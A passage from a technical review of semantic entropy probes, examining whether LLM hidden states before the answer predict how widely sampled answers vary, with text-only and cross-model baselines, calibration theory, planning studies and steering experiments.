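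The starting accuracy of 26% is also well below the 64.8% that Kossen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA with short answers, and they do not explain the difference. The mean entropy of 1.84 nats fits the lower figure better. If the model were right 64.8% of the time, and every question it got wrong had the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, the questions it got right would still need to average about 1.59 nats, roughly the entropy of five equally likely answers. The experiment probably used a different prompt, selection of questions or marking rule from the main tests. This doesn't undermine the direction of the result, but with a starting accuracy of 64.8% there would have been less uncertainty for the passage to remove, and the probe's score might have changed less.

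### Transfer to new question sets

A probe that relies on peculiarities of its training questions should do badly on other questions. Kossen and colleagues therefore tested their semantic entropy probes on question sets not used in training, and tested accuracy probes the same way. The semantic entropy probes did better for every model. For short answers, their average advantage was 7.7 AUROC points (hundredths) for Llama-2-7B, 7.9 for Llama-2-70B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini and 10.5 for Mistral-7B. For long answers, it was 2.2 for Llama-2-70B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B.

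These gains are in predicting wrong answers, not semantic entropy. They are also relative to accuracy probes, which may themselves transfer badly. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn to recognise subjects on which the model is usually right or wrong, which helps little if those subjects are rare in the new question set. A semantic entropy probe could also rely on cues from the question and still outperform an accuracy probe, if its cues transfer better. One such cue is the number of plausible answers, which affects the spread of answers in any question set. The advantage over accuracy probes was particularly large on BioASQ, where this cue should be most useful.

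Kossen and colleagues also give two different accounts of the training. In the main text and the appendix, they describe training each probe on one question set and testing it on the others, but in the caption to their layer-by-layer results, they describe training on all the sets except the one used for testing. According to the appendix, the average gains come from probes trained on a single set. This is the harder test, because a probe trained on three sets has more chance to learn cues that work across all of them.

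### Predicting from the question alone

Kossen and colleagues checked semantic entropy probes mainly with the added passage and the new question sets. They report no baseline that uses only the question's text, and none that uses another model's hidden states. Shi and colleagues came somewhat closer to a text baseline with their check of HotpotQA's difficulty ratings, but a difficulty rating is only one crude feature. Most of the evidence from stricter controls concerns probes that predict whether an answer will be correct.

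A text-only control trains a classifier on the same labels as the probe but without access to the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to know many facts. From the question alone, it predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets. Seo, Lee and Yeo then removed some of the cues they had identified. They left out questions with only two possible answers from HotpotQA and Mintaka, another set of factual questions. In ParaRel, where the model's accuracy differed greatly by subject, they tested on subjects absent from the training data. The table compares the text classifier with a small neural network that reads Llama-3-8B's hidden states before it answers.

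| Questions | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka, all | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| ParaRel, all | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Both predictors were less accurate without the cues, so the hidden-state probe had been using them too. But the probe still scored higher than the text classifier in every case, and Seo and colleagues treat the difference as an estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This difference is only a rough guide, because AUROCs are not additive. In the example with 100 questions, subtracting the format-only score from the better probe's score leaves 0.07, even though the better probe ranked the open questions well above chance.

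Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes at the last prompt token with four text baselines, the most generous of which also included each question's subject and expected difficulty. On 784 questions written for the study, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, a difference within the noise. Even this comparison slightly favours the probe, because Kazei took its best result from 29 layers. But for Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best baseline by 25 points on the trivia set PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA. Most of that lead remained when Kazei applied a probe trained on one question set to another.

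Model size does not explain the difference, since the lead on PopQA was only about 6 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests Llama 3's post-training as the explanation. One stage trained the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently but incorrectly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If this explanation is right, how much a probe can detect about a model's knowledge depends partly on whether training encouraged the model to track that knowledge.

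The same study found more information in the hidden states about what a model was going to do. On questions that the model either declined or got wrong, probes predicted which would happen 7 points better than the best text baseline for Qwen3-1.7B and 16 points better for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei argues that a refusal is the model's own decision and has to be encoded somewhere, while correctness depends on the world and need not be. Semantic entropy also describes the model's behaviour, so a semantic entropy probe might beat a text baseline by more than an accuracy probe does. The analogy is imperfect because a refusal often shows in the first word of the answer, while semantic entropy depends on many complete answers.

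If a text baseline matches a probe, the probe's success needs no access to the model, but a probe that beats the baseline may still be reading only the question. Choo and colleagues tested their probes on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a document called "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for. The hidden-state probes beat the best text baseline by 20 to 24 points. Everything they had to predict was a property of the request, so their advantage came from hidden states capturing the request's meaning better than word counts or a small sentence encoder do, rather than from self-knowledge.

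Another proposed control is to train a probe on layer 0, the tokens' starting vectors. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) applies it to experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. If a layer-0 probe can predict the labels, the model could also predict them from the input alone, without access to its own states. When the labels were reassigned at random, which removed their connection to the input's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. For semantic entropy, a layer-0 probe would have to use the vectors of the question's words, because the last prompt token is always the same.

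### Comparisons within one question

Comparing different answers to the same question removes every cue from the question. Kirin (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. On synthetic logic problems, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right.

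On a second set of 1,164 problems, a baseline that combined simple features of the question with the probabilities of the generated tokens did about as well as the hidden states, which suggests the probe was partly recognising hard questions. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which question difficulty cannot explain. With only 73 pairs, this figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Another language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well, which means much of the information was visible in what the first model had written.

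This comparison is impossible at the last prompt token because each question has only one hidden state and one true semantic entropy there. An experimenter can only compare closely matched questions, such as who directed each of many equally obscure films, or keep the question the same and change the model.

### Another model's hidden states

A second language model can process the question as well as the first but has no access to the first model's internals. If a probe on the second model's hidden states predicts the first model's behaviour equally well, the original probe's success is not evidence that it uses information found only in the first model.

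Ashuach and colleagues tested whether probes predict a model's correctness better from its own hidden states than from another model's. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and took the hidden states at the final token of the question, before any answer. On complete test sets, the other model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics.

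That result is hard to interpret because the models agreed so often. On about 80% of the factual questions, a pair of models were either both right or both wrong. Any private information in the second model's hidden states about its own success would therefore usually predict the first model's success too. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. In this test, a model's own hidden states predicted its success on factual questions better than the other model's did, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. On mathematics there was no advantage at any depth.

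The factual advantage is small. In a version of the test that added a larger model, it averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC across layers on TriviaQA for the three main models. The published figures imply that the model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these disputed questions, and no more than about 0.59 at the best layer. Selecting these questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of that model's success now points to the wrong answer. The results suggest that hidden states contain some private information about factual knowledge, but that most of an accuracy probe's success comes from features that other models share.

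The same test would suit semantic entropy. Obscure or open-ended questions are likely to draw varied answers from many models, so a good overall AUROC from another model's hidden states would be unsurprising. Questions that one model answers consistently while the other's answers vary widely would be the informative ones.

### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues applied the same idea to what models say about themselves. They asked a model to predict a property of its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the response's second character or whether it would be an even number. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They trained one model on facts about its own responses and a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on new tasks.

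Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether models can predict the spread of their own answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated prediction of the second character would give "a" a probability of 0.7. They sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1 and compared the frequencies with the predicted probabilities. On an animal-naming task, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o's error in predicting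 Llama fell only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, so they gave no direct information about the spread. Llama improved less on other properties.

Because the models answered immediately, the hidden state just before the reply must have contained information about the distribution of their responses. A probe could plausibly find similar information there. But these models had been trained to predict properties of their own responses, and the prompt asked them to do so. A model given only a trivia question may never compute this information. The models also failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, and semantic entropy often concerns whole sentences.

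Later tests of self-prediction have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their responses, but each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Song and colleagues with tasks that included judging whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Self-prediction therefore seems to depend on the task and the training, and one success does not show that models generally have access to their own answer distributions.

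### The same question before and after learning

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples of self-prediction. On other prompts where this training changed its response, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The model had therefore not simply memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

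A similar experiment on a semantic entropy probe would keep the wording of the question the same, which the added passage did not. An experimenter could choose obscure questions on which the model's answers vary widely, then fine-tune the model on the answers to half of them. The original probe would be applied at the last prompt token before and after this training. If the probe reads the model's uncertainty, its score should fall for the questions the model has learned to answer consistently and stay high for the rest. If it reads only the kind of question, the scores for the two halves should stay similar. The untrained half is needed as a control because fine-tuning can shift the hidden states for all questions and so change every score.

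## Why would a model carry information about the spread of its answers before the first word?

Pretraining optimises a language model only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why its hidden state at the end of a question should predict how much ten complete answers will differ. Three explanations are plausible. The first token's probabilities may already reflect most of the spread, training may favour models that represent the probability of their leading answer, or the model may select its answer before it generates the first token. These explanations are compatible, but they fit different kinds of answers and models.

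### The first token

The top-layer hidden state at the last prompt token determines the probability of every possible first token. If every answer is a single token, the hidden state therefore determines the semantic entropy, which is then the entropy of the first token after merging synonyms.

For longer answers the relation is less direct. Let *T* be the first token and *M* the meaning of the finished answer. The rules of entropy give

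$$H(M) = H(T) - H(T \mid M) + H(M \mid T)$$

Here *H*(*M*) is the semantic entropy and *H*(*T*) is the entropy of the first token. *H*(*T* | *M*) measures how much the first token varies among answers with the same meaning, and *H*(*M* | *T*) measures how much the meaning varies among answers with the same first token.

Suppose we ask a model which country launched the first nuclear-powered submarine, and it answers "America" with probability 0.5, "USA" with 0.3 and "Russia" with 0.2, where each answer is one token. The first-token entropy is 1.03 nats. Of this, 0.53 comes from the choice between two names for the same country, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. The earlier example with Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne has no synonyms, so both entropies are 0.90.

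Anyone who can run a semantic entropy probe at the last prompt token can also compute first-token entropy from the same forward pass, without training anything, so this is the baseline a probe must beat. Kossen and colleagues did not compare their probes with it. The first token probably determined much of the meaning in the short answers they studied, and their probes did better in later layers, as one would expect if the probes were picking up the next-token distribution.

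A linear probe could approximate an entropy but not compute it exactly, because the softmax and the logarithm are not linear. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, grouped hidden states from one layer of a language model by the entropy of the next token and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of entropy, so a suitable direction could recover part of the ranking.

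*How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) hypothesizes that a concentrated first-token distribution is an early sign of confidence in the whole response, because uncertainty at the first step tends to grow as the text continues. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested how much of the spread in answers this distribution reveals. They gave 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA to three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then computed the entropy over the hundred most probable candidates for the first token with any content, skipping spaces and lead-ins such as "Answer:".

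This entropy predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and measuring what share agreed in meaning with the greedy answer gave 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang conclude that the entropy matches the sampling measure while taking less computation. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only about 0.02.

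The two measures had an average correlation of 0.67, so first-token entropy accounts for a little under half of the variance in agreement between samples. Some of the rest is noise from using only ten samples. A probe could account for what remains, but on short factual questions that may not be much.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared first-token entropy with a probe at the last prompt token. They collected one greedy answer and five samples for each of 4,000 PopQA questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Among the questions where none of the six answers was correct, they separated scattered errors, where at most two samples repeated the greedy answer, from repeated errors, where at least four did. First-token entropy distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model, compared with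 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe.

This is a poor result on a task very close to predicting semantic entropy, but Sadeghi and Becker had trained the probe to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct, not how widely they would vary. On that task, the probe did better than first-token entropy when they included questions that the model declined to answer, possibly because "I don't know" always starts with the same word. A refusal can therefore have a predictable first token even though the model has no answer to give.

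A probe can also beat a text-only baseline and still add little to the model's own output probabilities. Mishra and colleagues' physics probe beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 0.11 AUROC. But when they added hidden states to a predictor that combined their other baselines, the AUROC rose only from 0.705 to 0.772, and the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

Sentence-length answers are a harder test. If every answer to the Australian question begins "The capital of Australia is ...", the first token is always "The" and its entropy is zero. The semantic entropy is still 0.90 nats, all of it in the term *H*(*M* | *T*). If one answer in ten instead starts with "Australia's", regardless of which city it names, the first-token entropy rises to 0.33 nats, but only because the wording varies.

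Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted semantic entropy from the last prompt token even when the answers were long. This is therefore better evidence than their short-answer results that the hidden state contains more than the next-token distribution. The evidence would be stronger if they had reported how much the first tokens varied. Some sentences start with the answer itself ("Canberra is the capital"), and a model might use such openings more often when one answer dominates, so the probe could still be relying on the next-token distribution. Testing the probe only on questions where nearly all the sampled sentences start with the same token would remove this possibility.

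### Training pressure towards calibration

A model whose confidence does not match its accuracy predicts less well than it could, and next-token training penalises bad predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why a model might have information about its distribution over meanings, even though nobody trains it to.

They define semantic confidence as the probability of the leading semantic cluster, *C*\*. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among all questions where its confidence is *c*, the leading answer is right in a share *c* of cases:

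$$\Pr\big(y \in C^* \mid p(C^* \mid x) = c\big) = c$$

Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its average loss (the penalty for giving the correct text a low probability) by making its leading answer less likely on all these questions. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the answer's total from 0.7 to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

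In general, the correction multiplies the probability of every string in the leading cluster by a factor that depends only on the confidence:

$$\tilde p(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p(s \mid x)\;e^{\tau(p(C^* \mid x))\,\mathbf{1}[s \in C^*]}$$

The function τ assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. The indicator **1** equals 1 for strings in the leading cluster and 0 for others, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal for these corrections if none of them would lower its expected loss:

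$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p(y \mid x)\big] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to calibration. Some τ lowers the loss if and only if confidence and accuracy differ at some level.

The difficulty is that a language model produces tokens, not whole answers. To make an answer less likely, it has to adjust each next-token probability by the right amount. Nakkiran and colleagues show that it can do so with a set of intermediate confidences:

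$$g_i = \Pr\big(\text{the finished answer is in } C^* \mid x,\, t_1, \ldots, t_i\big)$$

The value *g*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of the leading answer before the first token, and later values take account of the text so far. The corrected next-token probabilities are then proportional to

$$p(t_i \mid t_{<i}, x)\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i\big]$$

where τ depends on *g*<sub>0</sub>. If Canberra is the leading answer and the model replies in one word, then *g*<sub>1</sub> is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", so the correction multiplies the first by 0.64 and leaves the second unchanged before rescaling. The model can apply it only if it has an estimate of *g*<sub>0</sub> when it chooses the first token. For one-word answers, this is a good reason for the hidden state at the last prompt token to contain such an estimate.

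This reason is weaker when the model answers in a full sentence. If "The" and "Australia's" are equally likely to lead to Canberra, *g*<sub>1</sub> is the same for both, and the correction changes neither probability. The estimate matters only at the name of the city, and the model can compute it there by attending to the question. Training therefore rewards having the information at the word where the answers diverge, which may not be the first.

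Nakkiran and colleagues' full argument has three steps. If a model has its intermediate confidences, it can easily learn the corrections. If the corrections are easy to learn, pretraining will already have made them. If no such correction can lower the loss any further, the model is calibrated. They prove only the last step in full. For the first, they prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities from the intermediate confidences, but not that training would find that circuit. They assume the second step and support it with a theorem about somewhat different networks.

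The argument predicts that a model with information about its answer distribution will be calibrated, but a calibrated model need not have a hidden state that summarises that distribution. It might instead have learned suitable answer frequencies separately for each topic. The pressure to remove errors during training favours developing the information, but this does not prove that the model develops it.

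More than 650 evaluations fit the prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between responses. This is consistent with the theory, because preference training does not minimise the next-token loss. These results do not establish that a calibrated spread amounts to a degree of belief.

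For a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how easily a model can learn to predict its own answers. They added rank-8 adapters to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they sampled 50 responses from the original model and reduced each to its final answer. They then trained the adapted model to give these answers immediately, with the same frequencies, whether or not they were correct.

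They scored each adapter by how far its loss exceeded the lowest loss possible, which is the original model's semantic entropy:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\text{adapted}}(C \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[H(x)\big]$$

A gap of zero would mean that the adapted model had learned the original's answer distribution exactly. Testing five model sizes with three styles of response (a short answer, a sentence, or step-by-step reasoning) gave 15 results. Models with a small gap were also well calibrated. The large gaps and large calibration errors came from step-by-step reasoning and from the smallest model's one-sentence responses.

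Fifteen points from one dataset are limited evidence, and the short-answer results add little because the adapter only has to reproduce what the model already outputs. The sentence results are more informative. The four larger models could easily learn to immediately give the answer they would otherwise have reached later in a sentence. This suggests that the information was present, or nearly so, at the end of the question. But training an adapter changes the network's computation, so the gap can be low even if no linear probe could have read the distribution from the hidden state before training.

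The theory also concerns the probability of the leading answer, which does not determine semantic entropy. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 nats when one other answer takes the remaining 0.4, and 1.50 nats when eight others share it equally. Entropy usually falls as the leading answer's probability rises, so information about one would still help a probe predict the other.

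### Settling on the content early

If a model's hidden state already strongly favored one answer by the end of the question, the model would give nearly the same answer every time. A probe that detected this could predict low semantic entropy.

G. and Lindsey looked for such early commitment with eight open prompts that asked a model to think of something, such as a food, a sport or a philosopher, and explain why it was interesting. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt at temperature 1 from a post-trained model and from its base model. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did, and it covered fewer topics overall.

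All 50 responses to a prompt start from the same hidden states. If the responses named twenty different foods, those states could not have determined which food the model would name. The base model's varied topics therefore rule out a firm choice before the first word. The post-trained model's uniform topics could result from such a choice, but the model might also start with a general remark and choose the same food each time only when it comes to name one.

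G. and Lindsey therefore also forced the response to start with an opening such as "Haggis is", after either the open prompt about food or a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. In all eight domains, the post-trained model's later next-token distributions had higher entropy after the open prompt, where the opening would often conflict with the topic the model was going to choose. The base model showed the reverse. This makes sense if the base model had not prepared a topic, so that the opening narrowed its options.

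Another experiment tried to locate where the model holds its intended topic. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B an open prompt, then asked it whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before it replied, they replaced the vectors that attention had stored for the user's prompt with vectors from the prompt about a specific topic. In all eight domains, at least one timing of this replacement led the model to wrongly attribute its own opening to someone else. This suggests that the prompt's positions hold information about the intended topic, which the model can later compare with what it wrote.

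These open prompts have no correct answers, so a narrow spread reflects habit rather than knowledge. Early commitment could therefore explain why a probe works on post-trained models even if the probe does not detect how much they know. Another explanation is needed for these models because the calibration argument applies to base models and is least convincing after preference training.

Probes have found information about upcoming text in many other settings. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on hidden states from the prompt to predict features of the model's greedy response. The networks could predict its length, the number of steps in a solution, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after an explanation. Predictions were better for post-trained models than for base models, and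 better for larger models within each family. But Dong, Zhou and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, and a person reading the prompt could also guess that a complicated problem will need many steps.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that hidden states in four models predict what kinds of events will come next in a story, generally less accurately for more distant events. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that how far ahead such information reaches depends on the task, and that models keep information about correct continuations that they do not use. This matters for semantic entropy because a probe could predict high spread from a hidden state that represents several candidate answers, but not from one that represents only a single planned answer.

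In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets, in which the first line constrains the last word of the second. They trained linear probes at the line break to predict this word, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. The probes worked well for the largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and the signal grew with model size. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. So hidden states can contain information about a later word when the earlier text constrains it, though not about upcoming text in general. A factual question constrains its answer in a similar way.

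Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes had worked there too. Those models still attended to the last word of the first line when they generated the rhyme. Similarly, the hidden state at the last token of a question prompt might contain information about the coming answer that the model doesn't use, because it uses the words of the question instead.

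### When the model reasons first

All three explanations become weaker when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The response may start with "First" or "Let's" whatever the answer will be, so first-token entropy is weak evidence of the spread of the final answers. The model may also have no particular answer until it has done the calculation.

The calibration argument fails for a related reason. To correct its confidence from the start, the model would need information about how often its chains of reasoning will end in each answer, but it reasons at length because it cannot produce the answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, these models were underconfident: the most common answer to a problem was almost always right, but often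 far fewer than 100% of the samples gave it.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured when the final answer becomes readable. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic logic problems with several candidate answers and trained small probes to predict which one it would choose. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 17.8% of the time, against 18.0% for guessing. Halfway through the reasoning, accuracy was still at chance. It reached 39% four tokens before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion and 86% one token before. Larger probes fitted the training data better but did no better on new problems.

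Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate in 97% of cases, but it predicted the final answer only at close to chance. A probe on reasoning text may therefore detect what the model is about to write rather than its final answer.

Other tasks give different results. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Han and colleagues could often predict its final answer before it had mentioned any option. Their probe here read all the reasoning so far, not a single hidden state from the prompt. Dong, Zhou and colleagues had predicted a choice from the prompt alone, but on common-sense questions that a model could probably answer without explanation. The answer seems to become available later when the model has to work it out than when it could have answered immediately.

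Semantic entropy may still be predictable in the second case, because predicting how much answers will vary does not require predicting the answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the logic problems, so repeated attempts at one problem would nearly always agree, even though no probe could read the answer from the prompt. A semantic entropy probe could correctly give these problems a low score by recognising them as a type the model reliably solves.

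## Does the model itself use what the probe reads?

A probe can predict semantic entropy from information that no later part of the network uses. Similarly, Ma and Rui's probes could predict an upcoming rhyme from hidden states that two of their models barely used.

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, because the probe and the later layers have separate weights. Each later layer responds to some directions in the hidden state and ignores others, while the probe learns any direction that correlates with its labels. For example, a hidden state might consist of just two numbers, *u* and *c*, that rise and fall together on ordinary questions. If the later layers use only *u*, a probe with the usual penalty on large weights will still put about equal weight on both. Adding 1 to *c* would then raise the probe's score without changing the model's answers, while adding 1 to *u*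 would change both. Testing on ordinary questions can't show which number the model uses, because the two always change together there.

Researchers therefore intervene on hidden states while the model runs. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here *v* is the direction and α is the strength. Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another, and ablation replaces part of the computation with zeros or an average. A positive result needs a control, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt the output. The model may still use the information after a negative result, since other layers or positions may also hold it.

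Showing that changes to the probed state change how widely the model's answers vary is separate from showing that the model hedges, declines to answer or reports low confidence because of that state, and each claim needs its own evidence. A direction in the hidden state could make answers more varied without the model using it to detect that they vary.

### Changing the spread of answers

The most direct evidence for the first claim comes from Han, Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, a 2024 workshop paper that builds on the original probes. They looked for a small set of neurons, here single entries of the hidden state, that could predict semantic entropy on their own. Their method was to train a linear probe with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights:

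$$\min_{w,b}\; \sum_j \ell\big(y_j,\, \sigma(w \cdot h_j + b)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term is the prediction error over the training questions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common penalty on squared weights makes weights smaller but rarely zero, because the penalty on a weight close to zero is negligible. The L1 penalty falls at the same rate as a weight shrinks, however small the weight already is, so many weights end up at exactly zero and the probe does not use those neurons.

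A very small number of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as the full hidden state did. When Han and colleagues intervened on these neurons, the semantic entropy of the model's answers changed. This is the right outcome to look for when testing the first claim, but the paper's abstract does not give the size of the change or compare it with the effect of intervening on other neurons. Both matter because damaging a network at random can also make its answers more varied. Damage would be a less likely explanation if semantic entropy fell and the most common answer stayed the same.

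G. and Lindsey got a negative result for a related quantity, the entropy of the next token. They grouped hidden states by next-token entropy and averaged each of the 20 groups. They then steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct towards each average in layers 4 to 20 and measured its output entropy in eight chat contexts and eight passages of web text. If this steering controlled entropy, the average for 0.9 nats should produce an output entropy of about 0.9, and a plot of output entropy against target entropy should have a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.011 for chat and 0.035 for web text. As the target rose from 0 to 0.93 nats, output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats for chat and 0.06 for web text.

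The chat result is more informative than the web-text result. The averages used for steering came from text the model had written itself in chat format. The model represents entropy in almost unrelated directions when it reads other text, so steering web text with the chat directions was likely to have little effect anyway.

Input surprise gave a different result. The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before reading it. Output entropy rose when G. and Lindsey steered towards the averages for high surprise and fell when they steered towards those for low surprise. It changed by roughly as much as the range of surprise they steered across.

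They found the same relation without steering. They kept the context fixed, appended one token from a chosen rank in the model's own distribution, and measured how the entropy changed from *H* to *H*′. If *S* is the surprise of the appended token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

A token sampled from the model has an average surprise of *H*, so the right-hand fraction measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The sensitivity *a* was similar in base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, so in chat the entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

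A semantic entropy probe is unlikely to be reading surprise at the last prompt token, because every prompt ends with the same cue, which should be easy to predict. Surprise may still affect semantic entropy during the answer. If the model samples an unlikely first word, the distributions for the following words become broader, and the finished answers may then differ more in meaning.

The two steering tests also differed in which layers they changed and how far they moved the state. The surprise test changed layers 0 to 39 and moved the state half of the way to each average, while the entropy test changed only layers 4 to 20 and moved it one and a half times the distance. The model has 80 layers, so those after layer 20 could have recomputed the entropy from information that the steering had not changed. Kossen and colleagues' best layers in 70-billion-parameter models were all above layer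 73. The entropy result is good evidence that the early representation of entropy does not control the output, but it does not rule out that a later one does.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they measured token entropy, which can change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. A direction with no effect on token entropy would probably have little effect on the meaning of one-word answers, but the result is weaker evidence about sentences, where the meaning may depend on a choice several tokens later.

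### Neurons that flatten the next-token distribution

Some neurons control token entropy through LayerNorm, which divides the final hidden state by the standard deviation of its entries before the matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> turns it into token scores. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that certain neurons in the last layer, which they call entropy neurons, write almost entirely in directions that *W*<sub>U</sub> maps to nearly zero.

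Such a neuron adds a vector *n* to the final hidden state *x*. The vector has almost no effect on the scores directly, but it makes the standard deviation *r* larger. Leaving out the step that subtracts the mean,

$$\frac{W_U (x + n)}{r(x+n)} \;\approx\; \frac{W_U\, x}{r(x+n)} \;=\; \frac{r(x)}{r(x+n)} \cdot \frac{W_U\, x}{r(x)}$$

All the scores shrink by the same factor, as they would at a higher temperature. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the effective temperature also doubles. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this raises the entropy from 0.50 to 0.64 nats, and the first token is still more likely.

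To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activation and measured how much the prediction loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the rescaling free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random neurons, freezing it made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, freezing it removed a substantial part of their effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

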